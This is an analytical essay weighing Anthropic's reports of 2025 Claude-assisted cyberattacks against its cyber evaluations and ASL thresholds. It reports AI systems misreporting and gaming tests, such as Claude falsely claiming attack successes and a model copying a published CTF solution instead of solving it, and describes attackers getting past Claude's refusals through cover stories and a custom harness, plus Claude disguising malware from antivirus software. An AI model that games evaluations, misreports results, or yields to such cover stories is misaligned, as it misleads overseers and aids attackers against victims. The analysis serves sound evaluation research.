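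Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives on 17 December 2025. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. The first confirmed attacks therefore took place around the start of September, when Opus 4.1 had been on sale for almost a month. The group may have been building and testing its framework before then.

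### What the 80 to 90% figure measures

Anthropic based its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work on the pace, volume and patterns of activity. It has defined the percentage in several ways. In November it gave the figure as a share of tactical work, and put the human part at 10 to 20% of "total effort". Graham said in his written testimony that Claude had automated 80 to 90% of the campaign's tasks, and in his spoken statement he gave the figure as a share of the work that had previously required humans.

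Claude's share of the tasks in an attack can be very different from its share of the working time. Suppose an attack consists of 100 tasks, of which 85 are password attempts that take Claude a second each and 15 are reviews that take an expert ten minutes each. Claude has done 85% of the tasks but accounts for less than 1% of the time.

The November report gives times for its two examples, a website attack and a database extraction. The human share is the person's time divided by the combined time of the person and Claude. Because Anthropic gives the times as ranges, the share depends on which ends of the ranges are paired.

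| Example | Claude's time | Person's time | Lowest human share | Highest human share | If short jobs had short reviews and long jobs had long ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website attack | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8% | 14% | 3–4% |
| Database extraction | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4% | 14% | 4–5% |

If longer jobs needed longer reviews, Claude did about 95 to 97% of the work by time, which is more than Anthropic's overall estimate. In that case, Anthropic must have counted human work that these examples leave out, or measured something other than time.

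Claude's high share of the work doesn't show that the work was difficult or that it succeeded. Someone who spends two minutes starting an ordinary network scanner and lets it run for four hours has done less than 1% of the work by time, with no AI involved. If Claude tried a thousand stolen passwords and none worked, its share of the work would still go up.

The figure is also compatible with close human direction. In the theft of Mexican government data, the attacker typed 1,088 prompts and Claude Code executed 5,317 commands. If each prompt and each command counts as one task, Claude did 83% of the tasks, even with more than a thousand instructions from the attacker.

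Anthropic's estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the group's framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system and said it took a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. As an invented example, suppose that building the framework took 200 hours, and that Claude then spent ten hours and a person half an hour on each of 30 targets. People would have done about 5% of the work if the building is left out, and about 42% if it is included. With 300 targets, the human share including the building would be about 10%, so the benefit depends on how often a group can reuse its framework.

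Klein and Graham also estimated that Claude did the work of about ten people under one human operator, which would make Claude's share ten elevenths, or 91%. Graham called the estimate preliminary and cited the 80 to 90% figure in support, so the two are probably not independent. Neither man said how skilled the ten people would be or whether they would have automated tools, which would make a large difference.

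The speed of the requests is better evidence, but it shows only that a person wasn't typing each one. Anthropic argued that several operations per second proved the use of an autonomous model. A simple program that sends Claude one small task after another could also produce that rate, and the group's framework did much of the sequencing.

### What the critics said and how Anthropic replied

Many critics complained that they could not check the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, wrote the day after publication that the report contained no technical indicators and that existing defences could already detect the techniques it described. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to release them publicly. Graham later testified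 that the partners included other leading AI developers.

That reply helps defenders who have such an agreement, but nobody else can use it to test Anthropic's claims about Claude. Public indicators would not be enough to test them either, because an internet address can show that an attacker reached a network, but not whether Claude or a person chose the next command. Logs would be more useful evidence, and according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, said he would want to see them. Graham's testimony did not include any logs.

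Beaumont also called Anthropic's previous report odd, according to Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*. He presumably meant the August report, which covers the extortion case. Parts of that report are easier to check, because the ransomware seller advertised on forums and samples of the Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal. But the extortion case has the same weakness as the espionage campaign, since Anthropic did not name the victims.

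In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray, a computer security academic at the University of Melbourne, suggested that Claude's habit of claiming successes it hadn't achieved might explain why the group got into only a few of its 30 or so targets. Graham's testimony partly supports this. He said that most of the attempts failed and that Claude had sometimes falsely reported success. But Anthropic has not said that the false reports caused the failures, and there is no figure for how often a skilled human team would have got into the same organisations. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence for or against Claude's ability.

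Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked what the AI had added. She pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks it had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done as well. She also asked how often people had to step in and how reliable the results were. A month later, Graham answered some of this by describing the approvals, the invented results and the absence of fundamentally new techniques. He did not compare the campaign with one run on standard tools, so there is no measure of uplift.

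#### How autonomous the campaign was

Anthropic staff described more human involvement than the phrase "largely autonomously" in its November report suggests. Klein said the campaign was not "fully automatic or fully agentic". He said that after Claude had listed a target's systems, a person reviewed the list before Claude started testing the systems for weaknesses. Graham described the same pause. The November report's written account of the phases doesn't mention this pause, and places the first human approval after Claude had found a weakness and tested an exploit, though CyberScoop counted at least four human checks in the report's diagram of the attack.

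The group's working hours also suggest that Claude often had to wait for someone to approve the next step. Klein said the group mostly operated from nine to six and not at weekends, and Graham added that the operators took lunch breaks. Both men offered this as evidence that the group was Chinese. A system that needed little supervision could have worked through the night, though the group may have kept office hours to look like an ordinary business customer.

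#### Why a Chinese group would use Claude

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose developer was likely to notice. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why China's hackers needed Anthropic if the country was doing so well in AI.

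Graham said the group probably chose Claude because it was strong at coding and at working as an agent. He also said the group went to considerable lengths to hide, using many accounts, giving separate copies of Claude different parts of the attacks, and sending its traffic through a network designed to conceal where it came from. These efforts count against Saade's theory, although the evidence for them also comes only from Anthropic. The group's motive matters here because a group trying to steal secrets quietly would have less reason to accept an inefficient tool than one staging a demonstration.

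#### Why repetition adds little

Some experts accepted Anthropic's account. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, published by the security training organisation SANS, Lee described largely autonomous espionage against about 30 American targets, although Anthropic had said the targets were in several countries. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

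Politicians' descriptions varied too. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "partially autonomous" in its headline. At the hearing three weeks later, Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the subcommittees, said that such campaigns could now run "with little to no human interaction". No member asked Graham how Anthropic had calculated the 80 to 90% figure. Graham testified under oath, which gives his statements somewhat more weight than a company report, but they are still Anthropic's account.

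### Which conclusions survive

The best-supported conclusions are the ones Anthropic could observe directly, which are that someone connected Claude Code to hacking tools, told it that the work was legitimate testing, and used it to run many operations against real organisations. Anthropic also had little reason to invent the weaknesses it admitted, such as the false results and failed attempts, and critics accepted those parts. Some intrusions fairly likely succeeded, because Anthropic says it notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who could have contradicted it.

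There is also evidence from outside Anthropic that this kind of automation was possible. CyberScoop mentions New York University researchers who built a similar framework in 2025 with a publicly available version of ChatGPT and automated large parts of a ransomware attack. FeedBagel's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude and Codex AI agents to breach 14 companies* summarises research by OALABS, which recovered more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from a compromised server. The attacker often gave only vague instructions. Unlike the GTG-1002 account, these sessions show what the person asked for and what the agent did. But they concern a different attacker, so they can't confirm Anthropic's figures.

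Claude's exact share of the work is much less certain, and so is the comparison with a ten-person team. The claim that the campaign ran almost without people should be rejected, because Klein and Graham both contradicted it. It is also unknown whether Claude got the group into any organisation that the group could not have entered with its usual methods.

If the attack reports overstate Claude's role, the view that the tests underestimated Claude loses the most support. The red teamers thought Sonnet 4.5 could not run mostly autonomous operations, and the attacks would not contradict them if Claude did only half the work under close human direction. The narrower criticism that weak pwn results ruled out less than Anthropic thought would remain. A professional group built its framework around Claude, so it evidently expected the help to be worth the effort.

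The view that the tests measured something else depends on much less of Anthropic's account. It requires only that Claude did many ordinary steps quickly while people and software kept it on course, which most of the sceptics would accept. Easterly's question is the main challenge to this view, because if standard tools could have done those steps just as well, the tests missed no important ability.

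Doubts about Anthropic's account of one campaign help the view that the verdicts were broadly right the most, but only by reducing the evidence against it. They don't show that Claude was incapable of more. Anyone who holds this view also has to explain the extortion case, where the concern about Claude doesn't depend on the 80 to 90% estimate. Anthropic had the ransom notes and the attacker's instruction file, and a model that helps one criminal threaten 17 organisations is a problem even if he makes every important decision himself.

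## Which parts of the attacks the tests covered

Whatever Claude's exact share of the work was, Anthropic described the jobs it did in enough detail to compare them with the tests. The table uses the tests listed in the Claude 4 system card, the closest match for the models the attackers could have used. A job counts as tested if at least one test required it, partly tested if a test required only some of it, and absent if no test required any of it.

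| Job | Example from the attacks | Closest test on the list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | The extortionist had Claude scan thousands of VPN endpoints | None, because the testers supply the target | Absent |
| Mapping a network | Claude listed hundreds of services for GTG-1002 | Network challenges and cyber ranges | Tested |
| Attacking websites | Claude found and exploited a server-side request forgery | 15 web challenges | Tested |
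| Using stolen credentials to move between machines | Claude tried stolen passwords and certificates on databases and internal services | Network challenges and, for Opus 4 only, cyber ranges | Tested |
| Hiding malware from defences | Claude disguised the extortionist's tools after antivirus software blocked one | Rev challenges, which involve analysing programs, not disguising them | Absent |
| Sorting stolen data | Claude ranked data by intelligence value and used financial records to set ransoms | Forensics puzzles, which involve reconstructing events from logs and files | Absent |
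| Working on many targets at once | Claude surveyed several organisations in parallel for GTG-1002 | None | Absent |
| Resuming after days | GTG-1002's framework picked up attacks where they had stopped | Cyber ranges, which involve long attacks but no stated interruption | Partly tested |
| Working with a person who approves steps | GTG-1002's operators approved exploits and the data to take | None, because the model worked alone | Absent |

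The tests covered breaking into a website, mapping the network behind it and moving through that network, but they left out most of the work of running an operation.

The lack of tests for sorting documents and writing small scripts matters less than some other gaps, because these are everyday uses of Claude and Anthropic didn't need a hacking challenge to know that it could do them. But the card's cyber chapter contains no estimate of what an attacker gains by combining these abilities with moderate hacking skill.

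The omission of malware evasion is harder to excuse. According to Anthropic's August report, Claude wrote disguised versions of Chisel, a program for tunnelling traffic through firewalls, so that Windows Defender would not recognise it. Claude also wrote a replacement that used none of Chisel's code. When some disguises failed, it suggested encrypting the text inside the programs and giving the programs the names of Microsoft developer tools. The ransomware seller and the Russian-speaking developer also relied on Claude to evade detection.

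Tests of evasion already existed when Anthropic published the Claude 4 card in May 2025. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, March 2025) described how Google DeepMind had tested one of its own models on 50 private challenges from Pattern Labs, now Irregular. Some of the challenges required the model to avoid detection by security software. The paper also warned that evaluations often overlooked evasion, obfuscation and persistence (keeping access to a machine after breaking in). Irregular included evasion when it tested Sonnet 4.5 in September. Anthropic has not said why its May list had no evasion test.

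Both of Anthropic's ASL-3 scenarios depend on scale, but no test on the list measured how many targets a model could handle at once or how quickly it worked.

### How the suite was weighted

The puzzles and network challenges add up to 58, not counting the three cyber ranges. The shares below are rounded.

| Category | Challenges | Share | Hard challenges | Part in the reported attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
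| Crypto | 22 | 38% | 9 | None reported |
| Web | 15 | 26% | 2 | GTG-1002's example break-in, and attacks on WordPress sites in Vietnam |
| Pwn | 9 | 16% | 2 | Linux exploits in the Vietnam campaign |
| Rev | 8 | 14% | 1 | GTG-1002's toolkit included programs for analysing compiled software |
| Network | 4 | 7% | 0 | Much of what Claude did inside victims' networks |

The crypto challenges test the ability to break flawed encryption, but Anthropic's accounts of the four campaigns mention no attempt to do this. The Vietnam attacker cracked passwords, which standard programs do by guessing, and the ransomware seller needed to make working encryption rather than break it. Anthropic included the category because a flaw in a widely shared encryption library could expose many organisations at once. The category therefore fits tests meant to detect help with catastrophic attacks much better than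 tests meant to predict extortion.

Anthropic wrote that network challenges "most closely simulate real cyber operations", and it treated them and the cyber ranges as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. The four network challenges therefore mattered more to its verdict than the 22 cryptography challenges.

The mix still affects the scores. Opus 4 solved 31 of the 58 challenges (53%), but 23 of the 36 outside crypto (64%). Excluding crypto also raises Sonnet 4's score from 43% to 50%. The effect is larger for the hard challenges, because nine of the 14 were in crypto. Of the other five, Opus 4 solved one and Sonnet 4 solved none. Five challenges are very little evidence of how the models would do on the kinds of hard problems attackers face.

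Anthropic kept these categories after the attacks. Its system cards for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have separate headings for web, crypto, pwn, rev, network and Cybench.

### Why a low success rate can be enough

Attackers don't need a reliable tool if they can try it on many victims. An attacker who gets into 10% of the organisations he targets can expect 3 successes from 30 targets, and his chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful, which fits a success rate of about 10 to 20%, a rate that would look like failure on most benchmarks.

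The expected three successes depend only on the average rate, but the 96% also depends on the failures being unrelated. If the attacker relies on a single technique that has a 10% chance of working everywhere and a 90% chance of working nowhere, the expected number of successes is still three, but the chance of getting any is only 10%. Real campaigns fall somewhere between these cases, because attackers vary their methods but a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

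A success rate low enough to be missed at pass@30 can still be useful to a criminal. A model that solves a type of problem in 2% of attempts would fail all thirty attempts more often than not, but if it were used once against each of 200 organisations with that problem, it would succeed about four times.

The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better* reports results, cited by Anthropic, in which Sonnet 4 found new vulnerabilities in real software about 2% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 about 5%. With repeated tries, Sonnet 4.5 found them in more than a third of the projects. Anthropic argued that giving a model many tries, though expensive, better represents a motivated attacker or defender working on a particular problem.

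A criminal with many targets also has the advantage that he can drop the difficult ones. The extortionist seems to have done this. One of the simulated examples in Anthropic's August report, which imitates a summary Claude Code wrote for him, lists several companies as abandoned targets.

To complete a whole attack 10% of the time, a model needs a much higher success rate on each step, because the rates multiply. If an attack has five steps and the model succeeds at each 63% of the time, it completes all five about 10% of the time (0.63^5). If the attacker can try each step twice, and the second try is as likely to work as the first, the success rate per step rises to 86% and the rate for the whole attack to about 48%. The tests barely covered two things that make second tries easier: software that records where an attack stopped, and a person who notices a failed step.

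GTG-1002 had no flag to confirm that an attempt had worked. According to Anthropic, the attackers' framework instead confirmed exploits through callbacks, in which the victim's server contacts a machine they control once an exploit works.

This helps an extortionist more than a spy, because an extortionist can target almost any organisation that might pay, while a group that needs one ministry's files has only a 10% chance of getting them.

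### What the refusal results mean

Refusals did not lower Claude's scores on the hacking tests, which measured whether it could solve a problem. GTG-1002 and the extortionist also needed Claude to agree to help with a crime, so they had to get past its refusals by posing as authorised security testers.

A hacking puzzle is a legitimate exercise, so a model has little reason to refuse it. The attackers' cover stories made real intrusions look like similar exercises. A result in the system card suggests that this could work. In a separate test of openly harmful requests on many subjects, the models refused nearly all, and Anthropic found that the failures were generally cases where the model missed a subtle harmful intention.

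A later experiment shows that refusals also depend on the harness, the software around the model. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked several AI agents to find weaknesses in a university's computer network, with the university's permission. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, refused. The researchers' own harness, ARTEMIS, used Sonnet 4 for its sub-agents in one configuration, and there were no refusals. They concluded that the harness and the prompts had bypassed Claude's refusals.

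Attackers who are still running into refusals get less out of Claude than the testers did, so the capability scores overstate what it can do for them. A cover story that works removes most of that difference. GTG-1002's story worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, so the limits of Claude's ability held the group back more than refusals did.

### Whether failed puzzles rule out danger

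A defender of the tests could argue that they didn't need to cover every job. If the model fails at a step the attack requires, its skill at other jobs, such as sorting files, doesn't matter. On this view, testers can concentrate on the hardest steps and treat failure there as evidence of safety. Anthropic reasoned this way about its pwn challenges.

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more careful approach. They analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware. They used data on past breaches and experts' estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or knowledge. They picked tests for those stages because AI help there makes the whole attack easier, while speeding up an easy stage changes little.

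*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) calls carefully chosen puzzles a "valuable proxy" for the risk of real attacks. Some puzzles include vulnerabilities found in real software, and a well-structured series can imitate a chain of attack steps.

The 2025 campaigns support part of this reasoning. Both Claude 4 models failed most of the hard challenges, and GTG-1002 used few advanced exploits and failed in most of its intrusion attempts. Sonnet 4 also did poorly as an attacker against other AI agents. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports 23 matches in which teams of agents attacked each other's machines while protecting their own. Twelve ended in draws, usually because neither team had captured a flag, and captured flags decided only three of the other 11. Only one team gained full control of a machine. A model that so rarely breaks into a defended machine is unlikely to run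 an advanced attack alone.

The reasoning fails where an attacker can avoid the hard step or get what it requires from somewhere else. The extortionist got in through VPNs, using weaknesses that Claude had found by scanning. GTG-1002 took most of its technical tools from open-source projects and supplied its own planning software. The ransomware seller didn't have to break into anything, because his customers would do that. Failed pwn challenges showed that Claude lacked a skill that none of these attackers needed.

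Google DeepMind's results also show that testing only one skill can be misleading. Its model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It succeeded 6.25% of the time on exploiting vulnerabilities, 30% on developing malware and 40% on operational security, which includes evading detection. Tests of exploitation alone would have made it look nearly useless and missed its best results, which were on a skill that the ransomware seller advertised. Each percentage comes from a small set of challenges, so the exact differences are uncertain. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not yet give attackers breakthrough capabilities and that AI mainly increased the speed and scale of their work, and Anthropic could have said much the same about Claude in May.

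The reasoning also requires a reliable ranking of difficulty. Many researchers rank Cybench challenges by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) warns that a model that solves a 40-minute challenge can't be expected to solve every quicker one. A model can therefore fail a supposedly easy challenge and still have the skill a particular attack requires.

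### Whether puzzle scores predict real attacks

Before their university experiment, Lin and colleagues had noticed that leading models scored around 50% or less on Cybench and similar benchmarks, while criminals were already using AI frequently and successfully. They thought the benchmarks must be missing important parts of real attacks.

Their experiment compared AI agents with ten paid security professionals on a live network of about 8,000 machines. Agents and professionals earned points for each valid weakness, based on how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit. The researchers evaluated the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work, to match the time they asked the professionals to spend. The table includes the three setups that have both a Cybench result and a score on the live network. CyAgent is a simpler harness from the Cybench project.

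| Setup | Cybench | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| GPT-5 with ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with CyAgent | 35% | 23.6 |
| Ten professionals | Not tested | 25.4 to 111.4 |

The two GPT-5 setups, ARTEMIS and CyAgent, got nearly the same Cybench result, and Lin and colleagues attributed the difference to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as CyAgent and beat five of the ten professionals. Sonnet 4 did worse than GPT-5 on Cybench but slightly better on the network with the same harness. These are mostly single runs, so the small differences mean little, but the gap between the two GPT-5 setups on the network is hard to dismiss. The Cybench results did not reflect whatever made ARTEMIS so much more effective there.

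The researchers also gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed. It found each of them with at least one level of hint, which suggested to Lin and colleagues that it had trouble recognising weaknesses, not exploiting them. If that applies to other models, a person who tells them where to look helps a lot. In the institutes' 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, an expert's hints did not help the model complete any of three tasks it had failed. That model was older and the tasks were different, so both results may be right.

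The network was more realistic than a puzzle but easier to attack than a guarded target. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions that they would normally have blocked. An attacker with the same harness might therefore have had less success.

High scores can be misleading too. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, at 240 CTF challenges. Of the 1,056 flags the models recovered, 72.9% came from an attack the model had carried out, and human reviewers confirmed that the model had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, mostly because the flag was exposed. On Cybench the unsupported share was 31%. In one Cybench challenge, Opus 4.8 could not reach the target website, so it found the organisers'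 published solution online and copied the flag.

Counting only the flags that came from an attack lowered every model's score by 17 to 23% and changed the ranking. Milner and colleagues did not test any of the models on sale during the 2025 attacks, so their percentages can't be used to correct Anthropic's May scores. Anthropic also reviewed some records for false successes, at least for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

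In their breakdown of the agents' work, about half the steps were reconnaissance, 19% were analysing vulnerabilities and 15% were exploiting them. Less than 2% came after the break-in, and most of those consisted of reading the flag, which ends a CTF puzzle. By contrast, three of the six phases of GTG-1002's campaign, from stealing credentials to keeping records, came after the group had broken in. A CTF score therefore doesn't show whether a model can do that work, however high or low the score is.

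*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses Cybench as a stand-in for "discrete technical operations", a narrower use than the 2025 edition's general case for puzzles might suggest. In its tests, agents often solved a challenge on the first try or not at all, because they failed to correct errors or change strategy. The 2025 attackers reduced that problem by giving Claude small jobs, checking its work and moving on when a target resisted. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), about an AI agent in a contest on industrial systems, describes a similar gap for defenders. A puzzle is fixed in advance and has a known solution, while real adversaries adapt and a suspicious sign may turn out to be harmless.

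## Whether the attacks met Anthropic's own definition of serious uplift

Test scores are indirect evidence of how much a model helps an attacker. The Claude 4 system card also describes that help in its definitions of two cyber labels, ASL-3 and ASL-4, so the 2025 cases can be compared directly with those definitions.

Each label has two clauses joined by "or", and Anthropic wrote all four in terms of what a model's capabilities "could" do. One convincing case is therefore enough to satisfy a clause, but a lack of cases doesn't prove that a model doesn't meet it.

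| Label | Clause | Closest case | Did the case satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 | Substantially uplift unsophisticated actors | GTG-5004, the ransomware seller | Probably, for writing malware |
| ASL-3 | Scale out elite actors | GTG-1002, the espionage group | Probably, if the group counts as elite |
| ASL-4 | Substantially uplift sophisticated state-level actors | GTG-1002 and the Vietnam campaign | Not shown |
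| ASL-4 | Massively scale up the operations of such actors | GTG-1002 | Possibly, depending on what "massively" means |

The table omits GTG-2002, the extortionist, because no clause of the definition describes him well. He probably knew too much to count as unsophisticated, and Anthropic didn't call him elite. His case is relevant to the threat of a large increase in small attacks, which Anthropic included in a threat model for ASL-3 but not in the definition.

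The model versions used in the attacks are unknown, so an attack that satisfies a clause of the definition is evidence about some Claude model of the time, not necessarily Opus 4 or Sonnet 4.

### The ransomware seller and unsophisticated actors

The seller apparently depended on Claude for all the difficult programming, yet his products had advanced features. According to Anthropic, the ransomware called the Windows kernel directly, which avoids the monitoring points that many security products rely on. It could load itself into legitimate programs without leaving files on the disk, and it created a new pair of encryption keys for each infection. According to Anthropic's summary of the August report, developing ransomware would previously have required years of training.

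If that is right, the uplift was very large. A person who could not write ransomware at all became someone who sold it.

Anthropic inferred what he could not do from his requests, which are weak evidence because a competent programmer who hands everything to Claude makes much the same requests as someone who has no alternative. Anthropic allowed for this by calling his dependence "apparent" and "seemingly complete". His apparent inability to fix the software when it failed is better evidence, because people who understand their own code can usually fix some of its failures.

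It is also unclear what he would have done without Claude. He could have bought another seller's ransomware and used or resold it. In that case, Claude enabled him to make ransomware instead of buying it, and the added harm depends on how many additional attacks his version made possible, which is unknown.

But the clause is about uplift to the actor and doesn't mention harm, so the case probably satisfies its plain wording. This is awkward because a 2024 model may have been enough for the version he was selling in January 2025, yet Anthropic concluded in February that the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well short of the ASL-3 thresholds overall.

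Either that conclusion was too mild about hacking, or Anthropic meant something narrower than its later definition. Its two ASL-3 threat models, which involve economic catastrophe and a substantial rise in the number of small attacks, suggest the narrower meaning. One seller with an unknown number of customers is not enough to demonstrate either outcome.

### The extortionist and the scaling of small attacks

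In the threat model about small attacks, unsophisticated criminals are held back mainly by the difficulty of automating their work. The extortion operator seems to have overcome that difficulty, since one person potentially affected at least 17 organisations, apparently in about a month. Anthropic wrote that a single operator could now achieve the impact of "an entire cybercriminal team".

Anthropic did not say how large a team it meant, and a team of thirty would imply much greater uplift than a team of three. Elsewhere in the same account, it made the weaker claim that such attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for one person to carry out by hand. That could be true even if Claude saved only a few hours per victim.

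Whether the case fits the threat model also depends on his skill. Anthropic published a simulated version of his instruction file, which includes a seven-step checklist for each new network and mentions relay attacks and delegation abuse, two ways of exploiting the trust between machines on a Windows network. The case fits only if he copied this material, perhaps from a forum, and was doing work beyond his ability. If he understood it all, he was a competent criminal working faster. Anthropic didn't say which it believed.

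The threat model also concerns the total number of attacks in the economy. A single campaign can show that the barrier is weaker than Anthropic thought, but not that the total has gone up.

### What 17 victims cost

The Claude 4 card gives cost estimates of a few million to tens of millions of dollars for an average attack on a large company, and $100 billion to $1 trillion a year in total. At $10 million each, attacks on 17 victims would cost $170 million, or 0.17% of the low end of the annual estimate and 0.017% of the high end.

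| Cost per victim | Total for 17 victims | Share of $100 billion | Share of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $17 million | 0.017% | 0.0017% |
| $10 million | $170 million | 0.17% | 0.017% |
| $99 million | $1.7 billion | 1.7% | 0.17% |

The average probably doesn't suit this case, because it applies to large companies and the victims included public bodies and religious institutions. One of the simulated "profit plans" lists an endowment and a donor database, so at least one target seems to have relied partly on donations. A small religious organisation would probably spend much less than $10 million on recovery. But recovery costs leave out some of the harm, such as the exposure of patients' records or of a defence contractor's export-controlled documents.

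The campaign was nowhere near a catastrophe. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic defined "catastrophic", as used in its policy, as hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or thousands of deaths, in a single incident. Even if "hundreds of billions" means only $200 billion, the $170 million is less than a thousandth of that, and it is spread over 17 incidents. The campaign is therefore not evidence against the May verdict that the models lacked catastrophically risky capabilities.

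The cost doesn't measure uplift, however, because uplift depends on what the attacker would have done alone. For the same $170 million in damage, Claude would have multiplied his output by 8.5 if he could have attacked two organisations in the same month without it, but increased his output by only 13% if he could have attacked 15.

By the same figures, even a few imitators could matter. Suppose, arbitrarily, that a 10% rise in the annual cost of attacks counts as substantial. At the low end of Anthropic's estimate, that rise is $10 billion, or 1,000 more victims losing $10 million each. An operator who kept up a pace of 17 victims a month would reach 204 in a year, so five such operators would be enough. At the high end, it would take 49. If the average victim lost only $1 million, it would take about 49 operators at the low end and 490 at the high end.

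Those numbers are probably too low. Anthropic called the 17 organisations "potentially" affected, few criminals could keep up that pace for a year, the easiest victims would run out, and Anthropic bans such accounts when it finds them. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be small compared with the number of people who commit cybercrime. Whether models like Claude 4 could cause the harm in the threat model therefore depends mostly on how many criminals could do what this one did, which Anthropic's tests didn't measure.

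### The espionage group and the higher level

GTG-1002 is the natural candidate for ASL-4 because it is a state-sponsored group. Anthropic's threat model for ASL-4 includes models that massively expand what existing state programmes do, and the attacks are more likely to have met this clause about scale. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude did the work of about ten people under one operator, and the group targeted about 30 organisations.

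The size of the expansion is uncertain. If people did 10 to 20% of the work, as Anthropic estimated, the same staff could in principle handle five to ten times as much as they could unaided. This assumes that the percentage measures human labour, and it ignores the time spent building the framework. Anthropic never published the number of operators or how many organisations the group had previously attacked each month, so outsiders cannot tell how its activity changed. The group also got into only a handful of its targets. Five times as many attempts would be a large increase in effort, but "massively" seems a strong word if most of them failed.

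The campaign also differs from Anthropic's expectation that uplift at this level would mainly help a state with few resources catch up with the best hacking groups. GTG-1002 already had plenty of resources and used mostly standard tools. Anthropic expected such uplift to lead to more frequent disruption by states and more high-impact operations, but this group copied information, and Anthropic reported no disruption.

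The other ASL-4 clause, about uplifting a state-level actor, has less support. Since the card treats scale as a separate alternative, uplift presumably means enabling the actor to do something it could not do before. Logan Graham of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team told Congress that the campaign involved no fundamentally new techniques. The Vietnam campaign also provides little support, because the attacker was already skilled and Anthropic described Claude as an assistant that enhanced an existing operation.

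The campaign fits ASL-3 better because GTG-1002 ran many copies of Claude at once inside its own framework, which is close to the ASL-3 scenario of elite actors running many operations in parallel. For that scenario, Anthropic had in mind criminals rather than states, and attacks already known to be capable of economic catastrophe, but the definition includes neither restriction.

The group can reasonably be called elite because it got into major technology companies and government agencies, even though it relied on common software and most of its targets kept it out. A definition of "elite" that excluded it would cover very few groups.

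The campaign probably meets an ASL-3 clause and may meet an ASL-4 clause, which differs mostly by the word "massively".

### Two things the reports cannot supply

All of these judgments lack a comparison with what the same attacker would have done without Claude. That would require information about the ransomware seller's earlier attempts, the extortionist's previous victims, or the espionage group's record before it built the framework, which Anthropic may not have.

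The August report comes closest to a before-and-after comparison in its account of a different crime, North Korea's placement of workers in remote technology jobs under false identities to earn money for the state. According to Anthropic, these workers used to train for years at elite universities, which probably limited how many the country could deploy. Anthropic found operators who held engineering jobs even though they seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without Claude. The earlier workers provide a historical baseline, and the comparison suggests that Claude gave a large uplift in passing for a programmer, but it isn't evidence about breaking into networks.

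Estimates from Anthropic's own staff offer another partial check on the ten-person figure. For the Opus 4.5 card, 18 employees, most of them among the company's heaviest users of Claude Code, spent over two hours trying the new model on their own research tasks. Anthropic reported that they estimated a median productivity increase of 100%, or a doubling, and a mean increase of 220%. Both are far below ten people's work per operator, even though the staff knew the tool well and had a newer model than GTG-1002 did. The gap is a reason to treat the ten-person figure with caution, although hacking many targets at once may suit parallel agents better than research does.

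"Without Claude" can also mean either without any AI or with a competitor's model, and the 2025 definitions do not specify which. Anthropic wrote in August that the patterns it had found were probably similar across all the leading models. If so, the uplift from AI could be large while the uplift from Claude in particular was small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes between the risk its models add to that of other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own.

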